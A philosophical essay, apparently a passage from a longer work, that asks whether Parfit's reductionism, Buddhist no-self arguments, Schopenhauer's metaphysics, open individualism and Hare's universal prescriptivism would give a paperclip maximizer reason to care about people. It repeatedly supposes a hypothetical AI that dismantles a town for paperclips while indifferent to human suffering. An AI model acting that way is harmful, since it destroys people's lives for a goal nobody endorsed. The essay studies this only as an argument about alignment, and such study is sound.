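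Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that our reason for doing something is seldom that we want to do it. When I help someone in need, my reason is that they need help. Likewise, the paperclip maximizer's reason is the extra paperclips. It gives no weight to its own wants as such, so it isn't inconsistent when it gives no weight to ours. This is a reply to anyone who objects that its real reason is "I *want* more paperclips", which does mention the maximizer, and who asks why our wants don't matter if its wants do. Pearce's complaint about Jane and her hamburger is close to this objection.

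Nagel's best reply is to start with Ruth instead of the maximizer. If Ruth has a reason to stop her pain, and all genuine reasons are agent-neutral, then the maximizer has a reason to stop her pain too, whatever it wants. It might not act on that reason, but people also fail to act on reasons they have.

But the maximizer can reject the first premise. It can agree that Ruth is as real as it is, and predict that she will reach for the painkillers, while denying that her pain gives anyone, including Ruth, a reason to act. Ruth could hardly deny that her own toothache gives her a reason to act. Nagel's opponent was a person like her, who treats their own pain as a reason to act but dismisses other people's, and such a person can't easily reject the first premise. Nagel's argument takes the reasons we already accept and makes them reasons for everyone, but it doesn't determine which considerations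 are reasons.

If every agent's ends were a source of agent-neutral reasons, the maximizer would have some reason to spare us, and we would have some reason to make paperclips. Nagel (1980) later took a more selective view, on which pain's badness gives everyone reasons, while other values remain tied to an agent's own projects. We would then have no reason to make paperclips, but the maximizer would still have a reason not to hurt us. But this is a claim about what is valuable, and the maximizer would need a separate reason to believe it.

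### Parfit's case against the Self-interest Theory

*Reasons and Persons* attacks what Parfit calls the *Self-interest Theory*, on which each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that their own life go as well as possible. The theory implies that anyone who knowingly does what is worse for them acts irrationally, but not that people are selfish in practice. It also requires equal concern for every part of one's future, so a pain next year should count as much as an equally certain pain tomorrow.

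Parfit imagines choosing a painful death that will save the lives of several other people. He knows the facts and is thinking clearly. He also knows that if he refused, he would feel no remorse and the rest of his life would be well worth living. The Self-interest Theory implies that his choice is irrational, which is hard to believe.

Its main rival is the *Present-aim Theory*, on which what you have most reason to do depends on what you want or value when you act. The simplest version, which Parfit calls instrumental, is based on the desires you actually have. A deliberative version is based on the desires you would have if you knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. On the *critical* version, some desires are irrational in themselves and don't directly give you any reason to act. This version can also include the claim that everyone is rationally required to have certain desires.

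Parfit thinks the Self-interest Theory can't defend itself against morality and the Present-aim Theory at once. An egoist may ask a moralist, "Why should I give up my happiness for someone else's?" But then a Present-aim Theorist may ask the egoist, "Why should I give up a pleasure now for a greater one later?" Sidgwick had raised the second question too, asking why, if the self is only a series of feelings, as Hume believed, one part of the series should care more about another part than about a different series. Parfit pursued this question, which Sidgwick had decided not to press.

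Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, explains why this is a problem for the egoist. The natural defence of prudence is that a pain next year will feel just as bad as a pain today, but someone else's pain feels just as bad too. If how a pain feels makes its timing irrelevant, it seems to make its owner irrelevant as well. Parfit therefore thinks we should either be neutral about both people and times, or allow an agent to favour both themselves and the present.

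A paperclip maximizer passes this test more easily than an egoist. It doesn't care who makes a paperclip or when, so it favours neither itself nor the present.

Parfit's other objection relies on his *reductionism* about persons. On this view, a person's continued existence just consists in physical and psychological continuity, which includes links of memory, intention and character. There is no deep further fact about whether some future person will be me. Parfit compares the truth that I will still be me in old age with the truth that modern Austria is still Austria.

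He also imagines dividing into two people, each of whom has his memories and character. He can't be identical to both of them, yet he thinks his relation to each is as good as ordinary survival. So identity can't be what matters in survival. What matters is psychological *connectedness*, meaning direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and *continuity*, meaning overlapping chains of such links. This leads to his argument:

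1. I have reason to be specially concerned about my own future. *(Motive)*
2. There is no deep further fact about identity, so connectedness and continuity are what give me this reason.
3. I am much less connected to myself in forty years than to myself tomorrow.
4. It isn't irrational to care less when one of my grounds for caring is weaker.
5. So it isn't irrational to care less about my distant future, and the Self-interest Theory is false.

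The conclusion that I may care less about part of my own life doesn't imply that I must care more about yours. Parfit also discusses what he calls the Extreme Claim, that if reductionism is true, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. He thinks people can reasonably accept or reject this claim, and that he has no argument to settle the matter. Neither accepting nor rejecting it extends anyone's concern to other people.

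Parfit takes concern for others from the morality his readers already accept. He describes a boy who starts smoking, knowing and hardly caring that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. If the Self-interest Theory is false, we can't say that all such recklessness is irrational. Parfit suggests we call it morally wrong instead, because the boy's future self is in some ways like another person, and it would be wrong to impose the risk of a painful early death on someone else. This reverses the boundary argument, because Parfit starts with what we owe to others and extends it to our future selves. If the boy thought he owed other people nothing, this argument wouldn't give him a reason to stop smoking.

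Parfit also reports that he grew less concerned about his own future when he became a reductionist, though he still cared about it much more than about a stranger's. He thinks evolution would favour this kind of concern, and that hard thinking might suppress it for a while before it returned. This is one man's account of himself, but few people have thought as hard about the boundary between persons. If his change in belief had such a limited effect on his self-concern, we should be careful about predicting large changes in an agent's motives from its metaphysical beliefs.

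### Could wanting paperclips be irrational?

Reductionism doesn't undermine the Present-aim Theory, because that theory starts with what an agent wants at the time of acting and doesn't require the agent to care about its whole life. A paperclip maximizer that becomes a reductionist still wants paperclips, so on the instrumental version of the theory it has most reason to keep making them.

The deliberative version gives the same answer unless full knowledge and clear thinking would remove the desire. Parfit considers whether they would remove irrational desires in general. A defender of the deliberative version could make this true by definition, by saying that nobody with a crazy desire is "thinking clearly", but then the claim is trivial. Or the defender could predict that clear thinkers will in fact lose such desires, but Parfit says it is hard to predict whether they will. The convergence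 claim is a similar prediction, and reductionism gives us no reason to expect it to come true for a desire that was never about persons.

On the remaining version, the critical one, Parfit suggests that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. But he allows some strange desires. He takes from Nagel the example of someone who likes the idea of parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket, and he calls this "an excellent whim". If that desire is not irrational, the maximizer's fondness for paperclips might not be either.

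The maximizer's indifference to everything else may be irrational, but it differs from Parfit's clearest examples of irrational concern, which involve arbitrary lines. These examples include Future-Tuesday Indifference and an imagined man who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but won't help people a quarter of a mile further away. The maximizer draws no such line, because it is equally indifferent to everyone's suffering. Parfit says that a person with no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational.

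We can add to the critical version the claim that everyone is rationally required to care about morality and the needs of others. The maximizer would then be irrational for lacking that concern. Parfit described this addition in 1984 and left open whether to accept it.

The consistency premise alone would not justify the addition. Chappell points out that the man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays could become consistent by ignoring all his future pain, which would be worse. Chappell explains why by appealing to an idea Parfit defended in his later work, that agony is worth avoiding whatever anyone wants. This is a value premise, and it would count against the maximizer even if the boundary between persons were as deep as Sidgwick thought.

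In Parfit's defence, he was arguing against a theory that he thought had dominated people's thinking for more than two thousand years, not looking for an argument that would move every possible agent. By "irrational" he means "open to rational criticism", and an agent can be open to criticism without caring about it. Many of his readers already cared about strangers, or about some cause, but believed it was irrational to act on that concern at their own expense. If his arguments work, those readers can drop this belief and do what they already wanted to do. The arguments can't change a paperclip maximizer's behaviour in this way, because it never held the belief.

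## Arguments that there is no separate self: Śāntideva, Schopenhauer and open individualism

Parfit argued that the division between persons is shallower than we think, but he didn't call it an illusion. Śāntideva and the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer did, and open individualists do today. The best-known verses in Śāntideva's poem deny that any self exists, whereas Schopenhauer and the open individualists think that a single being is present in all of us.

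### Śāntideva's argument

Śāntideva probably lived from the late seventh to the mid-eighth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His poem, the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, is a guide for bodhisattvas, people who seek awakening in order to benefit all sentient beings. The argument about the self comes in verses 90 to 103 of the eighth chapter. Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, translate these verses and compare several ways of reading them. As an argument, they go roughly like this:

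1. Everyone is like me in wanting happiness and not wanting to suffer. (90, 94–96)
2. Other people's suffering doesn't hurt me, but neither does the suffering of my future body, and I protect myself against that. (97–98)
3. A person is only a series of moments and a collection of parts, as an army is only soldiers. So there is no real person for suffering to belong to. (101)
4. Suffering therefore has no owner, and nothing distinguishes mine from anyone else's. (102)
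5. Suffering should be prevented. (103) *(Motive)*
6. So all suffering should be prevented, wherever it occurs. (102–103)

Priest and colleagues think the comparison with my future body is weak by itself. If I drink too much tonight, my future self will have the hangover and a stranger won't. That causal tie gives me a reason to be prudent even if I have no permanent soul. In the verse about armies, Śāntideva tries to answer this objection by denying that things tied together in this way form anything real.

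The poem's history may explain why the passage seems to contain two conflicting views of the self. In an older, shorter version, other beings are parts of one world, and we should protect them as the hand protects the foot. This widens the self to include others. A later editor added most of verses 100 to 113, including those about ownerless suffering. In the added verses there is no self at all, which may also remove the usual reason for minding a pain.

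Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, turns this into a dilemma. (*Anātman* is the Buddhist doctrine that there is no self.) If Śāntideva allows that persons exist by convention, as armies do, then I have a conventional tie to my own future and can put it first. Harris discusses Paul Williams's point that I can be selfish as long as I can tell myself apart from another person, Archibald. If Śāntideva instead insists that persons are fictions, it's unclear why I should care about anybody's future, including my own, and Harris thinks that total apathy would be as rational as altruism.

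Williams concluded that the argument works only if even everyday persons don't exist, which would leave nobody to follow the bodhisattva path. In *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, Wetlesen (2002) disagrees. According to Harris, Wetlesen reads Śāntideva as having a wider conception of the self, in which other people's selves are part of one's own. This reading would leave someone to follow the path, but it again requires an agent that cares about itself.

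Mark Siderits tries to escape the dilemma by rejecting the assumption that pain matters only if somebody has it. On his reconstruction, persons aren't ultimately real but pains are, so pains exist impersonally. Either these impersonal pains are bad, or no pain is bad, including the pains we call our own. Siderits finds the second option absurd. He thinks we treat ourselves as persons only because doing so prevents pain efficiently, since I'm better placed than you are to look after my gums. Harris replies by imagining a world in which suffering occurs only in flashes unconnected to any other mental event. He has no intuition about whether anyone ought to prevent it.

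### Why should suffering be prevented?

Śāntideva himself asks in verse 103 why suffering should be alleviated. In Vesna and Alan Wallace's translation, which Harris uses, he answers that everyone agrees it should be. In the translation by Priest and colleagues, he answers that nobody disputes that *if* suffering should be alleviated, all of it should be.

A paperclip maximizer is a problem for both versions. It would dispute the Wallaces' version because it doesn't agree that suffering should be prevented. It could accept the other version and still do nothing, since it sees no reason to alleviate any suffering. The fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator rGyal tshab states this alternative when he says that if there is no reason to eliminate other people's suffering, there is no reason to eliminate one's own. He expects his readers to find that unacceptable, but the maximizer already treats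 any suffering of its own this way.

Harris takes Śāntideva's readers to be Buddhists who already denied the self but hadn't committed themselves to helping everyone. Because they belonged to a tradition devoted to ending suffering, Śāntideva could reasonably appeal to their agreement that suffering matters.

Even so, Harris thinks the appeal is selective. Most people agree that suffering should be prevented and that it's all right to favour yourself to some extent. Śāntideva uses the no-self doctrine to overturn only the belief about favouring yourself. But the doctrine could also undermine the belief that suffering should be prevented, if people hold it partly because they think suffering happens to lasting persons.

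rGyal tshab's own reading avoids this difficulty by starting from the premise that suffering is bad in itself. If that's true, we have a reason to eliminate it wherever it occurs, and "because it's mine" adds nothing. Priest and colleagues object that this premise already contains the conclusion. It is a value premise, and it doesn't need the no-self doctrine.

The verses may be a meditation exercise rather than an argument. They belong to a chapter on meditation, and Harris (2018), in *Altruism in the charnel ground*, notes that most of that chapter consists of exercises for becoming disenchanted with worldly existence. Someone who has already decided to relieve suffering could think about the absence of a self when selfishness gets in the way, and think of people as real again when compassion fades. John Pettit had defended Śāntideva by saying that selfishness comes from clinging to a self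 and disappears when the clinging does. Harris answers that ending the clinging removes an obstacle to compassion but doesn't produce compassion. Used this way, the verses might help a half-hearted altruist a lot, but selfishness isn't what stops a paperclip maximizer from caring about people.

### Schopenhauer's three incentives

In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), Schopenhauer traces all human action to three incentives. Egoism is the desire for one's own well-being, malice is the desire for someone else's suffering, and compassion is the desire for someone else's well-being. He holds that only compassion gives an action moral worth.

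Schopenhauer finds compassion mysterious because it requires another person's pain to move me as directly as my own does. He rejects the theory that I briefly imagine I am the one suffering, because I know throughout that the pain is the other person's and feel it as theirs. His metaphysical explanation starts from the claim that things can be many only because they occupy different places or times. He follows Kant in holding that space and time are just the way our minds present the world, so he concludes that reality in itself isn't divided into individuals and that the same being exists in every living thing. He thinks compassion is an intuitive recognition of this unity, for which he likes to quote a Sanskrit formula meaning "that art thou".

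His account is especially relevant here because it includes malice, a motive to harm that isn't self-interested. Hassan (2024), in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang*, stresses that egoists hurt people as a means to something else, whereas malicious people want the suffering itself and will sometimes sacrifice a great deal to cause it. They may enjoy the suffering, but only because they already wanted it, which is Butler's point about appetites again.

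Schopenhauer thought that seeing through individuality would remove malice as well as egoism. Both rest on the belief that other people are wholly separate from me, and the malicious person draws the sharpest line of all. But whether the insight removes malice depends on what else the agent wants, which we can see by adding a term for malice to the earlier formula:

V = s(b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + …) − m((1 − b₂)w₂ + (1 − b₃)w₃ + …)

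As before, each w is a being's welfare, each b is how far the agent counts that being as self, and s is how much the agent cares about whatever it counts as self. The new weight m is how much the agent wants beings it counts as *other* to suffer. Suppose the agent can lower one victim's welfare by 10 without affecting anybody else.

If s and m are both 1 and the boundary is in place, the act is worth 10 to the agent. With the boundary dissolved, the victim counts as self, so the act is worth −10 and the agent stops. But if the agent is purely malicious and s is 0, dissolving the boundary makes the act worth 0, because the agent has no others left to hate but also no reason to be kind. An agent that wants as much suffering as possible, no matter whose it is, isn't affected, because its goal is world-directed.

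Schopenhauer can leave out the last two agents because he thought that egoism is part of the essence of every human and animal. So every malicious person he considers also cares about their own well-being, and that concern can extend to their victim once they realize that the victim is themselves.

Sandra Shapshay has raised a different problem, which Hassan discusses. If vice is a failure to see that we are all one, the egoist and the malicious person fail equally, so it's hard to explain why malice is worse. Part of Hassan's answer is that malice and compassion both involve caring whether someone else is suffering. If an egoist and a sadist each give someone what they believe are painful electric shocks, then learn that the victim was an actor who felt nothing, the egoist won't care, but the sadist will be disappointed because he wanted the pain to be real. This also bears on Nagel's argument,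 which relied on recognising other people as equally real, because a sadist can recognise that and be all the keener to hurt them.

Schopenhauer's list of motives does not include the paperclip maximizer's. He assumes that every motive concerns somebody's well-being or suffering, either the agent's or another being's. *Schopenhauer on Malice*, the published version of Hassan's article, mentions that Schopenhauer later added the desire for one's own misfortune, but that also concerns somebody's welfare. He could try to include the maximizer by using his definition of well-being as whatever accords with a will, so that more paperclips would count as the maximizer's own well-being. That would confuse whose desire it is with what the desire is for, a mistake Butler exposed.

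The unity of all things might not give the maximizer a reason to favour people over paperclips anyway, because if it is one with the townspeople, it may also be one with the wire. In *Schopenhauer on the Content of Compassion*, Marshall defends the traditional reading, on which compassion is a recognition of that unity, and argues that Schopenhauer doesn't restrict compassion to sentient beings.

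Schopenhauer also did not expect argument to make people good. He believed that character is innate, and that teaching can help people understand how to get what they want but can't change what they want. You can show an egoist that cooperation benefits him, he wrote, but you can no more talk him out of egoism than you can talk a cat out of liking mice. He thought that the knowledge that matters morally is intuitive, and that a good person with no talent for philosophy already has it.

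### Open individualism

Philosophers sometimes contrast open individualism with two other views of personal identity. On *closed individualism*, the common-sense view, each of us is a separate subject who lasts for a lifetime. On *empty individualism*, which is close to the Buddhist position, no subject lasts longer than a moment. On open individualism, there is a lasting subject, but only one. The philosopher Daniel Kolak named the view, and Arnold Zuboff and Magnus Vinding have also defended it.

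It gives the boundary argument its simplest form:

1. There is only one subject of experience, and I am that subject.
2. So every pain is my pain.
3. I have reason to prevent my own pain. *(Motive)*
4. So I have reason to prevent every pain.

This is a powerful argument for an egoist who accepts the first premise. Hurting someone for a small gain would be like stealing from their own pension, and they could see that it was foolish without becoming any less selfish.

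A paperclip maximizer could accept the first two premises and reject the third. It might believe that it and the people in a town are the same self, and still dismantle the town.

A defender might reply that the townspeople's desires are now also the maximizer's. If there is one subject, it wants paperclips in one body and wants to stay alive in ten thousand others, and acting only on the first desire seems arbitrary. But Parfit's point about reasons applies here too, because the maximizer gives no weight to its own desires as such. It could agree that it has ten thousand desires to stay alive and treat them like any other desire whose satisfaction would mean fewer paperclips.

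The defender could also say that if the maximizer were the townspeople, it would feel their terror, and nobody can be indifferent to terror. Open individualists do think it feels their terror in one sense, because the one subject feels everything. But it feels that terror in the townspeople's heads, where it makes the townspeople run away. Believing in open individualism doesn't give me your toothache, and it wouldn't make the townspeople's fear affect what the machine does.

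In LessWrong's discussion of the Qualia Computing post, a commenter asks why AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, plays to win against a copy of itself, and whether longer training would lead it to recognise the copy and offer a draw. AlphaGo presumably has no views about personal identity, so its behaviour isn't evidence about an agent that accepts open individualism. But the example shows that two identical systems can work against each other, because each was trained to win for its own side.

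Michael Johnson, replying to that commenter, suggests that believers in open individualism might not always cooperate. Some might think that computation is fundamental, and others that physical states are. Johnson expects these two groups to have trouble coordinating and to compete for resources, even though both think that everyone is the same subject. They would disagree about where that subject's experiences are and what would improve them. Astra's argument relies on the assumption that experience can be objectively good or bad, as well as on identity.

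### Are paperclips empty too?

All these arguments are about the self, whereas a paperclip maximizer's goal is about paperclips. But Śāntideva belonged to the Madhyamaka school of Buddhism, which holds that nothing exists independently. Everything depends on causes, on parts and on how we divide up the world, and Buddhists call this lack of independent existence *emptiness*. If paperclips are as empty as selves, perhaps understanding that would weaken the maximizer's goal without any appeal to self-concern.

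The most promising version uses the older Abhidharma philosophy, which many readers think underlies verse 101. On that view, anything made of parts exists only by convention, but momentary events such as pains are ultimately real. This seems to give suffering the advantage over paperclips that the argument needs, since a paperclip, like an army, is a collection of parts.

But an agent can want something that isn't ultimately real. A general who learns that an army is only soldiers will still recruit more of them. Similarly, the maximizer can restate its goal as having matter arranged in the shape of paperclips for as long as possible. In Yudkowsky's formula, T₁ would then stand for how long the first such arrangement lasts, and every plan would get the same score as before. The maximizer might have to decide whether a half-bent piece of wire counts as paperclip-shaped, but having to settle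 borderline cases is no reason to give up the goal.

Suppose its goal really did require paperclips with an independent essence. Once it understood that there are none, every plan would score zero. It would then have no reason to dismantle the town, which would be an improvement, but losing that goal wouldn't give it a reason to protect the town.

In Madhyamaka, suffering is empty like everything else and exists only by convention. Priest and colleagues point out that if we could disregard whatever exists only by convention, we could disregard suffering too. So if emptiness is a reason to give up making paperclips, it is an equally good reason to give up helping people.

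Buddhists have a good answer to this when it comes to helping people. Emptiness is supposed to loosen our clinging to things, and we can stop clinging to an aim without abandoning it. Later in the poem, Śāntideva considers the objection that if there are no beings, nobody has the task of saving them. He grants that the effort rests on a delusion, but says we should keep this delusion to relieve suffering. But a maximizer could likewise keep the convention that paperclips exist to make more of them, and do so calmly. People have combined detachment with very different aims, as when Zen teachers in wartime Japan recommended it to soldiers.

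Supporters of a proposal called Contemplative AI hope that an AI that sees its goals as empty will be less rigid about them, which might still make it safer. But an agent that is less rigid about making paperclips has to give some weight to something else, and the emptiness of its goals doesn't determine what that is.

Some Buddhist schools hold that compassion is the mind's innate nature and appears once clinging is gone. Harris doubts that Madhyamaka Buddhists can say this, since they deny that anything has an intrinsic nature. Even if it's true of people, it would be a fact about how human minds are built, and it wouldn't apply to a paperclip maximizer, which by definition has no compassion underlying its goal.

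### What Tibetan monastics fear

People care about themselves, so denying the self could in principle change how they behave. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists from Bhutan, Indian Hindus and Americans. They expected the monastics to fear death less and be more generous.

The monastics denied the self. When asked how connected they felt to their future selves over periods of up to five years, they answered 6.1 out of 100 on average, and 95% said they coped with death by thinking that no self persists. The researchers then measured how much people feared the destruction of the self, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also asked some of the groups to imagine having a fatal illness and a single dose of medicine, which they could take to live six more months or give to a stranger,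 who might gain anything from a month to more than five years.

| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would keep the medicine in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
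| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |

The people who denied the self most firmly were the most afraid of losing it, and the least willing to give up six months of life to give a stranger five more years. When the researchers asked thirty Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should, the scholars' average fear score was 2.23.

The study compared existing groups, so it can't show that the teaching caused the fear, and the choice about the medicine was hypothetical. The monastics may have thought they would do more good with the extra months than a random stranger would. They also weren't more afraid of death overall than most of the other groups. Nichols and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which beliefs about the persistence of the self did affect how much people gave to charity.

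Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics sincerely believed the doctrine but still felt like lasting selves, because remembering the past and imagining the future sustain that feeling. Tibetan philosophers similarly distinguish a belief in the self that people pick up from bad philosophy, which argument can remove, from an innate sense of self, which only long meditation can shift. None of the monastics were long-term meditators, so the study does not show whether years of practice would have made them less afraid or more generous.

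## People who serve an ideal at their own cost

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the British moral philosopher R. M. Hare gave an argument meant to move selfish people by having them imagine trading places with those they harm. He saw that it wouldn't move a sincere Nazi who was willing to suffer the same harm for the sake of his ideal. Such a person is something like the paperclip maximizer, and Hare later rebuilt the argument to deal with people of this kind.

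### Trading places

Hare thought that people commit themselves to more than they realise when they use words like "ought". On his theory, *universal prescriptivism*, moral judgments are prescriptive, meaning that anyone who sincerely agrees that something ought to be done also wants it done, and will do it if it falls to them and they can. Moral judgments are also universalizable. If I judge that you ought to do something, I have to judge the same about anyone in a situation just like yours, including me.

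A universal principle can be detailed. In *Hare's Error*, Gale quotes Hare's example that "Never kill people" is no more universal than a version with exceptions for self-defence, adultery and judicial execution. But a universal principle can't mention a particular individual, so I can't add an exception for myself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes the case Hare used to show how this works. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B says only "I will put A in prison", Hare has no argument against him. But if B says "I *ought* to put A in prison", he accepts a principle that applies to all creditors in his position, so he also has to accept "Let C put me in prison". He doesn't want that, so he has to take back the "ought". Hare thought the argument would work even if B owed no money, because B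 would still have to accept "Let my creditor put me in prison if I am ever in A's situation".

Hare's argument allows A and B to be as separate as Sidgwick thought people were. But B does have to mind going to prison. If he didn't, he could accept every one of these imperatives and lock A up with a clear conscience. So the argument also needs the concern premise, though it uses the logic of "ought", rather than a claim about personal identity, to get from B's interests to A's.

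It also seems to prove too much. In *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)*, Pigden (1996) describes a guilty prisoner who challenges the judge to accept "Let me go to prison if I am in the prisoner's shoes". Hardly any judge wants that, so hardly any could pass sentence. Hare answered that the judge must also imagine being one of the people the prisoner would rob if released, and should choose the action that meets the weakest objections overall. This is close to utilitarianism, and Pigden asks whether Hare derived it from the meaning of moral words or assumed it to rescue his account of them.

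### The fanatic

Hare's Nazi believes that his ideal of a good society requires killing the Jews. Suppose someone proves to him that he and his family are Jewish. Oliveira (2021) explains in *Fanático moral*, a defence of Hare, that a consistent Nazi would have to agree to go to the extermination camp with his family. If he agrees, he has met the demand that stopped B. He can sincerely say "Let them kill me if I am a Jew", and Hare can't accuse him of misusing the word "ought".

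Hare explained the difference between B and the Nazi by distinguishing interests from ideals. B's wish to stay out of prison is an interest, something he wants for himself. An ideal is a view about what makes a person or a society good, and someone can hold it without benefiting from it. In the book's chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963), Hare treats both pursuing ideals and reconciling people's interests as parts of morality. His "liberal" pursues an ideal only within the limits of a principle that takes everyone's interests into account. His "fanatic" lets the ideal override everyone's interests, including his own.

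Norton (1977), in *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?*, explains why Hare's test fails against the Nazi. Asking people to universalize their interests can show which ones they have to give up, because interests aren't universal to begin with, but ideals already are. The Nazi's ideal is world-directed, since it doesn't refer to him or anyone else in particular, so he makes no exception for himself that the test could expose.

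A paperclip maximizer also passes Hare's test, and more easily than the Nazi does. Suppose it is about to dismantle a town, and Hare asks whether it can accept "Dismantle the town even if I am one of the residents". It can, because it values only paperclips, whereas the Nazi would be giving up his own life and his children's lives, which he presumably values for their own sake.

According to Oliveira, Hare's reply about the Nazi was that most fanatics are "impure". They reason badly, have their facts wrong, or can't imagine what it is like to be their victims, and they would give up their ideal if they overcame these failings. A "pure" fanatic knows all the facts, imagines the victims' suffering vividly, reasons perfectly and still wants to go ahead. Hare conceded that such a person is logically possible, but he thought there were hardly any. *Kant and the Sincere Fanatic* (1978) quotes his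 remark about people who would accept anything to prevent interracial marriage: "they are surely very few." Hare thought pure fanatics couldn't do much damage on their own, so the main danger was that they would recruit ordinary people by hiding facts and stirring up emotion.

Oliveira cites Robert Fullinwider (1977) for the criticism that universal prescriptivism seems to have no logical argument against the pure fanatic. Norton similarly complained that Hare relies on "fortunate contingent facts" where he needs a moral argument. Berki went further in *Interests and Moral Ideals* (1974) and rejected Hare's sharp distinction between interests and ideals. He thought we can tell liberals from fanatics only by the content of their principles, not the form.

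The rarity of pure fanatics may have been enough for Hare's practical purposes. Most people who said they wanted the Jews dead would not have agreed to die if they had discovered a Jewish grandparent, and pointing this out might have shaken some of them. But pure fanatics are rare largely because few people hold an ideal more strongly than they want to stay alive. This gives us no reason to expect pure fanatics to be rare among agents that don't care about their own survival.

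### Hare's repair

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to show that even a pure fanatic makes a mistake. The new argument goes roughly like this:

1. If I judge that I ought to do something to you, I have to accept that someone should do the same to me if I were exactly in your position, with your desires as well as your circumstances.
2. I can't make this judgment properly unless I fully know what your position is like.
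3. If I fully know what I would want in some position, I must now want the same thing, equally strongly, for the case in which I am in that position.
4. So I now have your preferences, as well as my own, to take into account.
5. I should weigh them all as I would weigh conflicting desires of my own, and do whatever satisfies them best overall.

The third step, which the American philosopher Allan Gibbard named *conditional reflection*, is the new one. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, notes that Hare said Gibbard "gets me right". The Nazi used to accept "Let them kill me if I am a Jew" because that is what he wants now, as a Nazi. But if he fully knows how desperately a Jewish prisoner wants to live, then by conditional reflection he wants just as desperately not to die in the case where he is that prisoner. He can then no longer sincerely accept the imperative,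 unless something else outweighs this new desire.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, gives a gentler example. A teacher wants to cycle to a meeting, and this preference has strength 4. Two students are already waiting and would prefer the teacher to drive, with strengths 3 and 2. After imagining being each student, the teacher has all three preferences. The combined preference for driving (3 + 2 = 5) outweighs the preference for cycling (4), so the teacher ought to drive.

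Even after the repair, a fanatic's desire can outweigh his victims' if it is strong enough. If a hundred victims each want to live with strength 100, a Nazi's desire to kill them would outweigh theirs at a strength of 10,001. According to Oliveira, Hare accepted this consequence but thought it very unlikely that anyone's desires were so strong. That is again a claim about human beings. A programmer could assign any number to a machine's desire for paperclips, though it is unclear whether that number would measure the same thing as the strength of a human desire. Rabinowicz calls even the assumption that we can compare the strength of different people's desires highly contentious.

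Hare also had to explain why an ideal should count for no more than any other preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered that letting my ideal override other people's stronger or more widespread desires is a kind of egoism. This makes the fanatic look like B after all. But that answer is right only if the fanatic puts his ideal first because it is *his*, when he does so because he thinks it is correct. Butler had warned against confusing who has a desire with what the desire is for, and Hare seems to confuse them here. The fanatic may be wrong about what matters and extremely arrogant about his own judgment, but neither makes him self-interested.

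### Doubts about conditional reflection

Hare regarded conditional reflection as a conceptual truth. Rabinowicz offers the counterexample of a sadist. I know that if I were a sadist I would want to cause pain, but it doesn't follow that I now want anyone to suffer in that case, because I think the desire would be corrupt. The Nazi could say the same about his victims' desires. He might think that a good Jew in his ideal world would want to die, and that wanting to live shows a lack of proper values. This is revolting, but to rule it out Hare would have to show that the Nazi's desire is corrupt and the prisoner's is not, and he was supposed to be able to argue from the logic of moral language without making judgments of that kind.

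Rabinowicz also suggests that conditional reflection might be a requirement of rationality rather than a truth about concepts. An agent could then violate it without contradiction, and the dispute would be about what "rational" means, as it was for the consistency premise.

Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, objects that the desires I am supposed to acquire aren't really mine. In the bicycle example, the teacher can imagine being John, with John's body, character and impatience, but the person imagined seems to be John, so it's hard to see why John's impatience should move the teacher. Hare needs "I might have been Napoleon" to mean more than that I can imagine what being Napoleon was like. He even allowed that I can consider situations in which I am a stove or a mountain, though he saw no point in it, because I can't care what happens to me if I become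 one.

Even if both desires belong to the teacher, they may not conflict. The teacher wants to cycle today, and also wants not to be kept waiting in an imaginary situation in which the teacher is John. Cycling today satisfies the first desire without frustrating the second, since the imaginary situation never happens. G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson both noticed this gap. Hare tried to close it by requiring the teacher to find one verdict that applies to every version of the case. In a dispute between two people, the stronger desire then wins. But with three people, if the teacher's desire to cycle has a strength of 4, John's opposing desire 3 and Mary's 2, the teacher's desire beats each student's in turn. Cycling then wins even though the students' desires add up to 5.

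Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a different way to reach a single verdict. The teacher starts with the preferences (4, −3, −2), one for each position, and has to replace them with the same number in all three places while changing them as little as possible. On the usual geometrical measure of distance, the best replacement is the average, −1/3, so the teacher should drive. Other measures can give different results. For preferences of (6, 0, −3), the average is 1, but if we add up the sizes of the changes instead, the best replacement is 0. Hare's utilitarian conclusion therefore depends on a choice of measure that he never defended, and Rabinowicz admits that he can't fully explain why the usual measure is right.

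Gale doubts that demanding one verdict would lead to equal weight for everybody anyway. Universalizability requires treating like cases alike, and a rule that always gives one kind of interest extra weight does that. For example, "Whenever paperclips and people's lives conflict, choose the paperclips" is a universal rule.

Daskal thinks a restricted version of Hare's argument survives these criticisms and places important constraints on moral judgments, though it doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself. Pigden says of this repair that a person can still be a consistent fanatic if conditional reflection isn't true, or isn't a conceptual truth.

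### The maximizer and the word "I"

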